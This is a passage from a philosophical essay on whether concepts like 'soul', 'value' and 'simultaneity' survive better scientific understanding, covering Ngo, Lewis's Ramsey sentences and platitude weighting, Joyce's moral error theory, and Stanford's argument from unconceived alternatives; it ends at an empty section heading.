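Yudkowsky can only appeal to what the confused person already finds plausible, and suggests that it isn't very sensible to become someone who sees no value in any possible world. The argument is also circular, because "should" is itself one of the concepts that may need rescuing, and Yudkowsky uses it to say that we should rescue our values. He answers that the circle is consistent, because once we have rescued "should", we will still think that we should have done so. But he has already conceded that consistency doesn't determine which option is right, so this answer can show at most that a rescue is permissible.

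### Values that may not fit a better theory

The AI researcher Richard Ngo is less confident that there will be much to rescue. On his account, people evolved drives that tended to help them pass on their genes, learned rough rules for satisfying those drives, and came to value some of the rules for their own sake. Such rules depend on rough concepts, and Ngo worries that many of these concepts won't fit a much better understanding of the world.

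One of his examples is a person who thinks betting is wrong. They may later learn enough about probability to see every decision under uncertainty as a kind of bet, even getting out of bed. They can't avoid all bets, and betting is no longer a special category in their theory of decisions. A critic replied that betting is still a good category, since it has a high risk and a high reward, while buying groceries has a low risk and a moderate reward. The critic is right that a person who disapproves of casinos can go on avoiding them, just as a gardener can pull up weeds even though botanists have no such category. But if they disapproved of betting because they thought it was wrong to risk money on an uncertain outcome, they have learned that their reason applies to much more than casinos.

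In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo asks whether people's values would become more or less alike as their picture of the world improved, and gives an example of each. An egoist who accepts Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree may start to care about people who are partly the same person as him, which brings him closer to someone who cares about everybody's pleasure. In the other example, two people who both refuse to coerce others come to see their own minds as made up of parts that want different things and put pressure on each other. One decides that only the coercion of other people matters, while the other decides to stop forcing herself to do things as well. Ngo doubts that only one of these responses is reasonable.

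Ngo does think some answers are unreasonable. Most of us would call it irrational to deny that "soul" is a meaningful concept and still value people's souls. He adds that a bookmaker could offer people who make inconsistent choices a set of bets that is certain to cost them money, and they can't escape by refusing to bet if every decision is a bet. This is a good reason to avoid conflicting values, but it doesn't help the altruist decide whether to give up on souls or to care about suffering instead, since neither choice has to involve a conflict.

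### Replies to Ngo

One critic of Ngo argues that real values survive any change in our picture of the world. People kept valuing each other after learning that humans are collections of atoms, and just redefined what they valued. On this view, someone who says they value faith in God may really value the sense of purpose that came with it, which they can now seek directly. Or they may have valued faith only because they thought it was accurate, in which case they have lost nothing they valued for its own sake.

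The critic compares a person who loses their faith to a child who comes home expecting a cake and finds none. The child is disappointed but still values cake. The comparison is convincing for a value that concerns one thing among others, but many believers think God's existence is what makes other things good, and the child doesn't think that about cake. Another reader described a robot that cares only about pleasure and then learns that nothing in its universe can feel any. The critic agreed that such a universe would be worthless to the robot. So someone can keep a value, in the sense that they would still welcome the thing if it existed, and be left with nothing to do.

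The same critic suggests that we could define real values as the ones that survive changes in our picture of the world. This raises the hindsight problem again, because any value that disappeared would count as never having been real, and the claim that real values survive would be true whatever happened.

Another reply is that the values don't survive, because the person who held them doesn't. Medieval Christians valued human beings as immortal souls. They never changed their minds, but were replaced by later generations with a different concept of a human being. Similarly, a devout believer may be unable to recognise a future atheist self as a legitimate heir, even if the law treats them as one person. Ngo's critic answers that religions may teach their followers to feel this way, and that people who have left often deny it afterwards. The studies of leavers don't settle this disagreement,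 because so few of the leavers in the survey about cooperation had been deeply committed. They do suggest that "a different agent" is too strong a description of the average leaver.

The third reply concerns happiness, which Ngo thinks might not make much sense to someone who completely understood minds. A reader objected that happiness is part of useful models of human beings. People also have preferences about how others interpret them, so future decision-makers who chose models without happiness would fail to respect what people want. There may be many accurate ways to describe a person, and it seems fair to insist on one that includes what the person cares about.

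People can reasonably insist on a model that includes what they value if that thing is real at some level of description, as happiness seems to be. An exorcist who insisted on a model that included demons would be refusing to accept that demons don't exist. An altruist can reasonably object to a description of a calf that mentions its weight and price but not whether it is in pain, but can't reasonably insist on a description that gives the calf a soul.

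### What the criterion leaves open

The criterion is about whether people will judge that a concept applies to anything. If someone's concept of God has a false theory built into it, the criterion predicts that better knowledge will lead them to conclude there is no God. It doesn't predict whether they will then despair, look for another authority or go back to their earlier moral feelings, and two people with the same concept could respond differently.

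Evidence about a person can still help us predict the choice. We could ask the altruist how they would treat an animal that screamed in pain but had no soul. If they would still refuse to hurt it, they already have a reason that doesn't depend on souls, and will probably keep it. If they have never considered the question, they may not have an answer until they invent one. Until then, an auditor can only describe the options and what would follow from each.

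Yudkowsky thinks it may be lucky that humans can't rewrite their own minds. A person who decides they shouldn't care about warmth still has the feelings, and may later change their mind. An agent that can edit itself could remove the feelings, and would then have no reason to put them back.

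## Listing a concept's commitments: platitudes and Ramsey sentences

The altruist could have answered the question about animals more easily by first writing down what a soul was supposed to be. The philosopher David Lewis developed a general method for doing this, and Frank Jackson later applied it to ethics. An auditor lists what people take to be obvious about a thing, treats the list as a definition of the word for it, and then looks for something that fits the definition.

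### The procedure

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) imagines a detective telling the guests in a country house how X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The detective never says who X, Y and Z are, but the guests understand the names, because X is whoever did the things that X does in the story, and likewise for Y and Z. If the guests learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did what X, Y and Z respectively do in the story, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

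Lewis thinks that new scientific terms get their meaning in this way. He admits that nobody ever introduced a word like "pain" as part of a theory, but suggests that it means what it would have meant if somebody had. To find out what such a word means, we can follow five steps:

1. Collect the platitudes, which are the claims about the thing that everyone accepts and knows that everyone else accepts.
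2. Join them into one long sentence.
3. Replace the word with a variable wherever it occurs.
4. Put "there is something such that" in front.
5. Find out what, if anything, makes the resulting sentence true.

Step 4 produces a Ramsey sentence, named after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, sets out the logic. If a theory $T$ introduces the new terms $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, then

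$$T[\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n] \quad \text{becomes} \quad \exists x_1 \cdots \exists x_n\; T[x_1, \dots, x_n],$$

where $\exists x$ means "there is something, $x$, such that". All the other words in the theory keep the meanings they already had. The Ramsey sentence implies everything that the original theory implied, apart from claims that use the new terms.

Step 5 can settle whether a concept survives, with no further decision needed. If "pain" means the state that plays a certain causal role, and physiologists discover that a particular brain state plays it, then pain is that brain state. Lewis stresses that this conclusion is deduced, not chosen for the sake of simplicity. Any choices come earlier, in deciding what goes on the list.

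In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson proposed using the same method for words like "right" and "fair". His list would contain the moral claims that people would still accept after discussing and criticising them thoroughly. This should remove some mistakes, but it also means nobody has the finished list yet.

### One realiser, several or none

Lewis says that anything that satisfies the whole description "realises" the theory. What the term names depends on how many realisers there are:

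- If there is exactly one, the term names it.
- If there are none, the term names nothing. Lewis compares it to "the moon of Venus".
- If there are several, Lewis again concludes that the term names nothing. Mars has two moons, so "the moon of Mars" doesn't pick out either of them.

Rudolf Carnap's version of the method let the term name one of several realisers, but Lewis objects that any choice among them would be arbitrary. He thinks scientists can reasonably hope that exactly one thing will fit. Adding claims to a description makes it less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit nothing.

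If the list is too short, the wrong thing can satisfy it. In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce (2001) gives a deliberately simple list for phlogiston: bodies store it, they release it when they burn, and soot consists almost entirely of it. Joyce treats these claims as false, but carbon comes close to satisfying all three. Wood and coal contain carbon, it leaves them as carbon dioxide when they burn, and soot is mostly carbon. Chemists also used phlogiston to explain why metals turn to powder when heated in air. Adding this claim rules out carbon, because pure metals contain none.

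A description can also be slightly wrong. Suppose the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, but it was really 11:37. Strictly speaking, the story is true of nobody, but we would still say that Y was Peacock. Lewis therefore lets a term name the nearest thing to a realiser, if it is near enough and nothing else is equally near.

We can build some tolerance into the description itself by requiring only that most of the platitudes are true. For three claims $F$, $G$ and $H$, the sentence would be

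$$\exists x\,\big[(Fx \wedge Gx) \vee (Fx \wedge Hx) \vee (Gx \wedge Hx)\big],$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Joyce points out that this amounts to listing all three claims and accepting anything that satisfies two.

Lewis defines the terms of a theory together, so either all of them name something or none do. If common-sense psychology were mistaken enough, "pain", "belief" and "desire" would all name nothing. An auditor who defines "soul", "sin" and "forgiveness" in one description could therefore conclude that nobody has ever forgiven anyone, because of a mistake about souls. To prevent this, the auditor should treat "forgiveness" as already understood if people can explain it without mentioning souls.

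### Scoring the soul

Suppose an auditor asks people about the soul and arrives at five platitudes. The soul does a person's thinking, makes them the same person throughout their life, and is the reason they matter morally. It is also immaterial and survives death.

The best candidate in modern science is probably the mind that a living brain produces. It does the thinking, its memories and character arguably make someone the same person over time, and its capacity to suffer is a plausible reason that person matters. It therefore satisfies three of the five platitudes, but it fails the other two because it depends on the brain and stops when the brain dies.

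The brain-based mind satisfies three of the five platitudes, which is just enough if "most" means more than half. There are 16 ways to choose at least three of the five (ten sets of three, five sets of four and one set of five), and the mind satisfies every platitude in only one of these sets. If we became convinced that personal identity depends on the body instead of the mind, we would count only two platitudes as satisfied, and "soul" would name nothing.

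The brain-based mind may also have a rival, because some philosophers think that people are animals of a certain kind. If they are right, the living human animal thinks, remains the same individual throughout life and matters morally, so it also scores three. Under Lewis's rule, a tie means that "soul" names nothing. We could break the tie with a sixth platitude. Strohminger and Nichols's participants expected honesty, but not fingerprints, to move with a soul to a new body, which fits a mind better than an animal. But an auditor who adds platitudes after seeing the candidates can choose which one wins.

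If one platitude is non-negotiable, a candidate that fails it is ruled out, however many others it satisfies. If a soul has to be immaterial, then neither the mind nor the animal can be one, and "soul" refers to nothing even though a candidate meets three of the five descriptions.

The platitudes can also have unequal weights. If platitude $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the weights add up to one, the score of a candidate $x$ is

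$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x),$$

where $s_i(x)$ is 1 if the candidate satisfies the platitude and 0 if it doesn't. The table applies this to three imaginary people. The first gives every platitude equal weight, the altruist uses "soul" mainly to decide who matters morally, and the churchgoer uses it mainly to think about the afterlife.

| Platitude | Met by a brain-based mind? | Equal weights | Altruist | Churchgoer |
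|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the thinking | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Makes someone the same person | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Is the reason people matter | Yes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Is immaterial | No | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Survives death | No | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Score of the brain-based mind** | | **0.6** | **0.8** | **0.3** |

If a candidate needs more than 0.5, the altruist should conclude that souls exist and are minds, while the churchgoer should conclude that there are none. Yet all three people accept the same five sentences about souls, so a survey of only which sentences they accept couldn't distinguish them.

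### Non-negotiable commitments and morality

In Joyce's test for whether a commitment is non-negotiable, we are translating an unfamiliar language and find a word, "schmogiston", that plays much the same part in explaining combustion as "phlogiston". The language's speakers deny one thing that our chemists say about phlogiston. If that denial alone would stop us from translating "schmogiston" as "phlogiston", the denied claim is non-negotiable. If we would reject the translation only if they denied all three claims on Joyce's list, then no single claim is non-negotiable, but it is non-negotiable that at least one of them is true.

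We can try this test with "soul". Suppose a people believe that everyone has a "shoul", which thinks, makes them the same person over time and gives them moral standing, but is part of the brain and dies with it. Most English speakers would probably translate the word as "mind". This suggests that being immaterial or surviving death is essential to a soul, but "mind" may just be a better translation. If a language had only one word for both soul and mind, a translator might use it for "shoul" without hesitation. The test therefore depends partly on what other words are available, just as it mattered that chemists had both "heat" and "caloric".

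Joyce's main example is the Polynesian concept *tapu*, a kind of forbiddenness that involves pollution. The pollution can pass from objects to people by contact, and certain rituals, usually involving washing, can remove it. Polynesians agreed about which actions were *tapu*, and they used the word every day without difficulty. Joyce nevertheless concludes that nothing was ever *tapu*, because nothing has this kind of pollution. Chemists could likewise point to any flame and say that phlogiston was escaping. Agreement about when to use a word therefore doesn't show that the word applies to anything.

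Joyce thinks the same is true of morality. He holds an error theory, the view that people's moral judgements aim to be true but systematically fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) compares this to an atheist's view of religion. The best-known argument for an error theory comes from John Mackie's *Ethics* (1977), although *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* denies that Mackie was any kind of moral nihilist. Joyce presents the argument in two steps:

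1. **What the concept requires:** A good car meets requirements that people have for cars, and a good chess move meets the requirement of helping to win. A morally good action is supposed to meet requirements that nobody has made.
2. **What the world contains:** There are no requirements of this kind. The universe doesn't require anything of us apart from what people want or demand.

It follows that no action is morally good. Kind actions still help people, and promises still make it easier to cooperate, but these benefits don't make an action morally good if the unmet requirement is non-negotiable. Mackie accepted that such a surprising conclusion needs "very solid support".

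In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis proposed that values are what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Such values depend on what we are like, so they lack the independence that Mackie thought values would need. Lewis granted that, strictly speaking, Mackie was right and nothing fully deserves the name "value". But he thought we could also speak loosely and give the name to something that deserves it imperfectly. He considered the choice between speaking strictly and loosely largely a matter of temperament.

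Temperament may not be the only guide, because we can also ask what people use the concept for. In discussing a different theory, Joyce compares two ways of getting James to do something. If we say that we want him to do it, he can reply that he doesn't care what we want. If we say that morality requires it, we seem to have given him a reason that applies whatever he cares about. Lewis's values would be less useful for getting James to act if he were disposed to value different things, though they would still help people who share our dispositions decide what to do. How much the missing commitment matters therefore depends partly on which of these uses is more important.

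Finlay, in *The Error in the Error Theory*, agrees with Joyce that nothing has absolute moral authority, but denies that moral judgements essentially presuppose it. Even if people assume it, Finlay argues, the assumption isn't part of what their judgements mean, because moral concepts apply relative to something and not absolutely. People likewise assumed that simultaneity was absolute, but it turned out to be relative to a frame of reference. Joyce found Finlay's interpretation of morality implausible. *The tale of a moderate normative skeptic* argues that since Joyce isn't sceptical about all norms, people could construct something close to morality and revise the concept instead of giving it up.

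Joyce's position has developed. His later paper *Metaethical pluralism* considers whether it may be permissible either to identify moral facts with natural ones or to be a sceptic. According to *How to Argue for the Error Theory*, Joyce criticises Mackie and his own earlier work in his 2024 book for relying too heavily on one or two master arguments. One of the book's three arguments is that there are no moral facts because they would require moral responsibility. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, finds all three unpersuasive. The argument from responsibility adds a possible commitment that is missing from Joyce's version of Mackie's argument, so even an expert who has worked on a concept for decades may not have a complete list of its commitments.

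Surveys give some evidence of what other people assume. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley reported in 2008 that participants treated moral statements as more objective than matters of taste but less objective than statements of fact, and that their answers varied with the moral issue. This counts against the view that everyone is equally committed to objective requirements. But someone can think a moral question has a correct answer without believing in requirements that nobody made, so the survey doesn't directly test Mackie's first step.

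An auditor who favours lenient scoring should also try it on concepts that everyone agrees are empty. Daly and Liggins point out in *In Defence of Error Theory* (2010) that an objection to moral error theory fails if it would also rescue astrology. Similarly, a scoring rule that saves "value" is too lenient if it would also save "witch". This test limits the choice of threshold, though Stich doubts that anything could fix the threshold exactly.

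Daly and Liggins add that people who accept an error theory don't have to stop using the words. Some philosophers recommend dropping the concept, as chemists dropped phlogiston, while others recommend continuing to use it without believing what we say. A former churchgoer, for example, could keep talking about souls without believing that souls exist.

### When almost anything fits

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that physics reveals only the structure of the world. His objection also applies to Ramsey sentences. Suppose a chemist has a candle, a lump of coal and a stone, and claims that the candle and the coal share a property that the stone lacks and that belongs only to things that burn. If any collection of objects counts as a property, then "being the candle or the coal" meets these conditions, and the claim is true just because the candle and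 the coal burn.

The same trick works for more complicated theories. If a theory describes only a pattern of relations, and its claims about what we can observe are true, we can always find relations that fit the pattern, as long as there are enough objects. The Ramsey sentence of almost any such theory would therefore be true. If a concept needed only a true Ramsey sentence to survive, almost no concepts would collapse.

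Lewis can reply that his Ramsey sentences describe more than a pattern. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* he discusses a proof by John Winnie that no theory has only one realiser. The proof allows an ordinary phrase such as "is bigger than" to change its meaning when applied to things we can't observe, but Lewis insists that such words keep their usual meaning. If the chemist says that the property is stored in the coal and *causes* it to burn, then "being the candle or the coal" no longer fits, because belonging to that collection doesn't cause anything to burn.

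Other philosophers have tried to answer Newman by restricting which properties and relations count, so that arbitrary collections don't qualify. This requires a way to tell genuine properties from arbitrary collections, which a list of platitudes about phlogiston doesn't supply.

An auditor can reduce this problem by leaving as many words as possible in place. In the case of caloric, "A weightless fluid flows into a body when it is heated" is true of nothing. The vaguer "Some quantity increases when a body is heated" is true of the body's temperature, its energy and usually its volume, so using it would make caloric seem to have survived, although it leaves out most of what people believed about caloric.

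### When the platitudes only refer to each other

Michael Smith raised another problem in *The Moral Problem* (1994). People often explain related words in terms of each other, and if we replace them all with variables at once, we may no longer be able to tell which is which. Smith called this the permutation problem and illustrated it with colours.

For example, there are reddish yellows, yellowish greens, greenish blues and bluish reds, but no reddish greens or yellowish blues. If we replace the four colour words with variables, we get roughly the claim that there are four properties, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, such that $w$ blends with $x$, $x$ with $y$, $y$ with $z$ and $z$ with $w$, but $w$ doesn't blend with $y$, nor $x$ with $z$.

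The colours satisfy this description if $w$ is red, $x$ is yellow, $y$ is green and $z$ is blue, but also if $w$ is yellow, $x$ is green, $y$ is blue and $z$ is red. In total, eight assignments satisfy the description, one for each way of turning or flipping a square so that its corners line up again. By Lewis's rule, none of the four colour words would then name anything.

We can fix this by adding platitudes that connect colours to other things. "Ripe tomatoes are $w$" leaves only two of the eight assignments, because yellow and blue could still change places. Adding "A clear daytime sky is $z$" leaves one. But these platitudes are poor candidates for core commitments, because we wouldn't change what we meant by "red" if growers bred only yellow tomatoes. The auditor could instead use a long list of such examples and require only that most of them hold.

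Lewis noticed a related circle. We can define the sensation of red as the one that red things cause, and red as the property that causes this sensation. Lewis thinks both definitions could be correct, even though nobody could learn both words from them alone. This is reasonable if we already understand one of the words, but the definitions don't help an auditor who is studying another culture's concepts and understands neither.

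Smith was mainly concerned with ethics, where people explain "right", "good", "fair" and "reasonable" largely in terms of one another. Jackson's list would also include platitudes that connect moral words to ordinary facts ("it is wrong to hurt people for fun") and to behaviour ("people usually have some motivation to do what they think is right"). These should rule out many permutations. But the more specific a claim about right or wrong is, the more likely people are to disagree about it, so it may be hard to find enough specific ones that count as platitudes.

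The problem can arise even with two words. If all we know about a religion's concepts is that nothing sacred may touch anything profane, we can swap "sacred" and "profane" without changing the description. We therefore can't tell from the description which things are sacred, and someone would need to show us a few examples.

### What people say and what guides them

Lewis includes only claims that people recognise. But people may apply a concept by following principles they can't state. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, develop this objection for everyday psychology. They begin with some of the things people can do with words like "believe" and "want":

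- describe people, as when we say that Columbus believed the earth was round
- explain what people do
- predict what people will do, usually correctly
- anticipate behaviour without putting it into words, as when spectators look towards a hot-tempered baseball manager whose star player has just been sent off
- recognise general truths about the mind, such as that someone who believes all scorpions are poisonous, and learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically conclude that Henry's pet is poisonous

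Lewis's platitudes are all of the last kind. Stich and Ravenscroft doubt that people rely on a stored list of them. There are almost infinitely many similar claims about scorpions, spiders and everything else, so people can't store each one separately. And the claims people recognise are probably too few to explain everything else they can do.

They compare this with grammar. English speakers can tell at once whether a sentence sounds right, but if linguists like Noam Chomsky are correct, most would need some training in linguistics to understand the rules they follow. Similarly, people may have an unconscious theory of the mind that produces their judgements about belief, including their agreement with the platitudes.

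"Folk psychology" could therefore mean at least two things. On what Stich and Ravenscroft call an external account, it is the set of platitudes people accept, or a tidy theory that implies them. On an internal account, it is whatever people's minds actually use. They point out difficulties for anyone who wants to show that folk psychology is false:

- On an external account, several equally simple theories might imply the same platitudes while making different claims about what lies behind them. It would then be unclear which theory had to be false.
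- On an internal account, people might be following something more like a recipe than a theory. A recipe can work well or badly, but it makes no claims, so it can't be false.

The second difficulty would undermine the criterion itself, because a concept that depended only on a recipe would have no false theory built into it. "Soul" seems unlikely to be such a concept, since people explicitly claim that souls survive death. The idea is more plausible for concepts that people mostly use without discussing them, such as "table".

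Lewis ties meaning to platitudes because a word's meaning is common knowledge among its users, and an unconscious rule isn't. He could therefore reply that Stich and Ravenscroft's hidden principles explain how we recognise beliefs but don't determine what a belief is. Stich and Ravenscroft don't insist on either use of the term, and suggest that someone who broadly agrees with Lewis could let the hidden principles determine the meaning instead.

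An auditor of goals should collect both kinds of evidence. The Tibetan monastics' fear of death suggests that what people say may leave out something that still guides their feelings. Questions about particular cases, like Strohminger and Nichols's, come closer to showing how people use a concept. A language model could quickly draft a list of platitudes from writing about souls, but the list would mostly contain what people say.

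### Making a forecast from the list

Lewis was undecided about which version of a theory should define its terms. If the original version does, a historian may know better than a physicist what "electron" means. If the current version does, the meaning changes slightly with every revision, even though nobody notices any trouble communicating. An auditor who wants to make predictions can avoid the dispute by dating the list of commitments. The concept of caloric in the 1820 dictionary and the one Maxwell described later would then be separate entries with separate forecasts.

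Completing the search for realisers requires knowing what the world contains, but the auditor can work out in advance which discoveries would leave a word with nothing to name. With equal weights and a threshold of more than half, "soul" can lose any two of its five platitudes but not three. On the churchgoer's weights, learning that nothing survives death would be enough to leave the word with nothing to name, because the other four platitudes add up to only 0.5. The altruist's concept could lose every platitude except the link with moral standing, which has a weight of 0.6.

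The auditor has to get the weights from outside the list, by asking what people want the concept for and which claims they would give up. The forecast also covers only commitments that somebody has put into words. Within those limits, someone in the eighteenth century could have made the forecast without knowing anything about neurons, provided they had asked the altruist and the churchgoer to rank the five claims as well as accept them.

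## Presuppositions nobody can yet state

Some assumptions are missing from an auditor's list because nobody has noticed them. People tend to notice an assumption when they think of a way it could be false. The belief that all swans are white is easy to notice because anyone can picture a black swan. But if nobody has thought of an alternative, people may not realise they are assuming anything.

### "At the same time" in 1890

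Suppose that in 1890 an auditor asks a careful physicist what has to be true for two distant events to happen at the same time. The physicist would have plenty to say, because this was already a practical problem. In Edge's *Einstein and Poincaré*, the historian Peter Galison describes how people in the late nineteenth century compared the time at distant stations by sending electrical signals down telegraph lines. The physicist's list might include these assumptions:

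- The clocks at both stations run at the same rate.
- The signal takes time to arrive, so we have to subtract its travel time.
- The signal travels equally fast in both directions, since otherwise we wouldn't know how much to subtract.

These are all about how to find out whether two events are simultaneous. The physicist would probably not have added that events that are simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all observers, however the observers are moving. That would have seemed too obvious to mention. To see why it belonged on the list, the physicist would have had to imagine two observers who disagree about whether the events are simultaneous, although neither has made a mistake. Einstein described such observers in 1905.

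Everyday experience gave no hint of this. Suppose two events a distance $L$ apart are simultaneous for one observer. For a second observer, who is moving along the line between them at a speed $v$ much lower than the speed of light $c$, the time between the events is about

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{vL}{c^2}.$$

If the events are at stations 1,000 km apart and the second observer is on a train moving at 30 metres per second, the difference is a third of a billionth of a second. But the earth moves round the sun at about 30 km per second. If one event is on earth and the other on a star 1,000 light years away, this speed can make a difference of about five weeks.

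The French mathematician Henri Poincaré came close to noticing the assumption. In his 1898 essay *The Measure of Time*, he observed that the order of our own experiences is clear to us, but that time outside our own minds is less clear. He later wrote that we have no direct intuition of whether events in two places are simultaneous (quoted in the notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein). According to Physics Today's *Einstein's Clocks, Poincaré's Maps*, his practical work on the French Bureau of Longitude helped persuade him that simultaneity is only a convention.

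Yet Poincaré didn't immediately see what was wrong with the old concept. Walter (2014), in *Poincaré on clocks in motion*, reports that Poincaré at first assumed that moving bodies contract but ignored the effect of motion on time, which he acknowledged only in April 1909. With Poincaré's help, an auditor in 1898 could have written down that distant simultaneity depends on a convention, but would still have had no reason to mark anything on the list as false.

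### From failed theories to missing rivals

Philosophers have argued for decades about how often scientists are in this position. In 1981, Larry Laudan published a list of twelve successful but false theories, including those of caloric, phlogiston and the crystal spheres that supposedly carried the planets. The list became the standard evidence for the pessimistic induction, the argument that if so many successful theories turned out to be false, many of ours probably will too. An obvious reply is that scientists have tested today's theories much more thoroughly.

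Kyle Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives is harder to answer in this way, because it is about scientists and not their theories. He set it out in a 2006 book and summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. It has four steps:

1. Scientists often choose a theory by elimination. They think of several explanations, compare how well each one fits the evidence, and accept the best.
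2. This method is reliable only if the true explanation, or something close to it, is one of those they considered. Otherwise they pick the best of a bad lot.
3. In the past it often wasn't. The evidence that scientists had also supported a very different theory, which nobody had yet thought of and which later scientists adopted.
4. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of every possibility, so there are probably such theories now.

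If the true theory is on the list with probability $q$, the probability that the winning theory is true can't be higher than $q$. If $q$ is 0.6, a theory that easily beats every listed rival still has at most a 60% chance of being true.

Stanford is worried about serious rival theories that later evidence could support, not far-fetched ones such as the theory that a demon is deceiving us. For instance, the evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's. He accepts that our best theories are better supported than any rival we have produced. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill similarly thought there were probably a thousand other possible hypotheses that, "for want of anything analogous in our experience, our minds are unfitted to conceive".

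Philip Kitcher answers that critics should produce a rival, and then we can decide whether to take it seriously. This is a good reason not to abandon a theory just because an unknown rival might exist. But an auditor still wants to know how likely such a rival is, because it would deny something the accepted theory takes for granted, and a goal may depend on that assumption.

### Three theories of heredity

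Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In his theory of pangenesis, Charles Darwin proposed that every cell in the body sheds tiny particles called gemmules. They circulate, multiply by dividing, collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring, where they direct its growth. The theory explained why children resemble their parents. It also explained why a trait can skip several generations, since gemmules could lie dormant.

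In Darwin's theory, the parent's body produces the material that shapes the child. Parent and child could instead be alike because the same inherited material shaped them both, as in modern genetics. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006), Stanford uses this case to show how a scientist can fail to conceive of a serious alternative.

Francis Galton gave rabbits blood transfusions to test whether gemmules circulate in the blood. The experiments failed to support the idea, and in the 1870s he proposed a theory of the second kind, in which a fertilised egg contains many hereditary elements. A few of these develop into the cells of the body, while the rest stay latent and can pass to the next generation. According to Novick and Scholl in *Presume It Not*, Darwin failed to see that such a theory was a serious competitor even after Galton presented one.

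August Weismann also separated the hereditary material from the rest of the body. He thought this material must differ between kinds of cell, so it had to break up as an embryo grew. Stanford argues that Weismann believed this only because he couldn't think of another way for cells to become different. Biologists now know that almost every cell keeps a full set of genes and uses only some of them.

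Weismann's mistake resembles the mistake about simultaneity more closely than Darwin's does. Darwin could have written down "gemmules exist" as an assumption, and he publicly called his theory provisional. Weismann made an assumption about what any mechanism would have to do, and he took it to be an obvious requirement.

Novick and Scholl reply that biologists as a group did better than Darwin. Most never accepted pangenesis. George Henry Lewes admitted that it brought together more facts than any earlier theory, but complained that every part was an inference. He and other critics wanted evidence that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin said, beyond the fact that they would explain heredity. Later geneticists met this standard by tracing inherited differences to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids.

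We can apply the same standard to current concepts before we know which will survive. It would have raised doubts about gemmules and about witches who cause disease, but not about absolute simultaneity, because nobody had introduced that as the hidden cause of anything.

### Whether scientists now search more widely

Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, argues that most of the failures are too old to tell us much. He estimates that at least 80% of all scientific work has been done since 1950. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, and theories such as evolution and the periodic table have been stable through decades of much more intensive research. Theories of light changed at least four times before 1915, a period in which scientists in all fields published about three million articles. If theories still changed at that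 rate per article, there would now be more than six scientific revolutions a year.

The growth that Fahrbach relies on hasn't stopped. *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) says that a well-known prediction from the 1960s, that this growth would level off, was incorrect. More research also helps to eliminate theories that nobody has thought of. Similarly, each new point on a graph rules out infinitely many curves through the earlier points, including ones that nobody has drawn, although infinitely many remain.

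Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, objects that Fahrbach gives the present a special status it may not deserve. Earlier scientists could have argued the same way. If scientific work doubled every 20 years, a physicist in 1890 could have said that seven-eighths of it had taken place since 1830, and that nobody in that time had needed to revise the concept of simultaneity. Fahrbach later answers in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence* (2016) that our best theories have made far more successful predictions than any rejected theory did. This is a real difference, but Newton's mechanics also had far more success than the theories before it.

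Fahrbach also leaves fundamental physics off his list of stable theories because he thinks it needs separate treatment. Simultaneity is part of fundamental physics, so his argument wouldn't have applied to it.

Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a different case for optimism. Even if individual scientists are no more imaginative than Darwin, they now belong to much larger and better-connected communities, which may think of more alternatives. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) replies that these communities discourage unusual ideas. Gentlemen like Darwin could study whatever they liked, but modern scientists usually have to persuade a panel of peers to fund a project before they start. The median age at which researchers with a PhD got their first major grant from the US National Institutes of Health rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. In one experiment, reviewers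 gave higher ratings to made-up studies that supported conventional treatments than to equally strong ones that supported unorthodox treatments.

This evidence suggests that funding favours familiar ideas, but it doesn't show that scientists think of fewer rivals overall, since there are many more scientists than there used to be. Fahrbach's argument is convincing for a claim like "bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases", which researchers have tested in many ways. It is weaker for claims about space and time, and weaker still for concepts like "person", which hardly anyone tests by experiment.

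### Whether the well-supported parts last

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists usually fail to think of the theories that will replace their own. But he calls the argument from this failure a red herring, because what matters is whether we can tell which parts of a theory will last. He thinks we should trust properties we understand well enough to manipulate. Physicists from J. J. Thomson to Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but they all believed it had a negative charge, and their experiments depended on this. By contrast, the early theories of heredity gave nobody this kind of control, so he thinks a careful realist wouldn't have been strongly committed to them.

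People can apply this test before a theory changes, as Stanford demanded. But "simultaneous" would have passed it in 1890, since engineers could use the concept to coordinate clocks across a continent. In a way that result would have been right, because those uses survived, but the test wouldn't have revealed that the concept worked for railway stations and not for distant stars.

Magnus (2009) rejects the charge that Stanford's argument is a red herring, because unconceived alternatives explain why science falls short when it does. An auditor needs this explanation as well as a count of past failures, because the explanation suggests where to look for the next failure.

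### Whether the failures are typical

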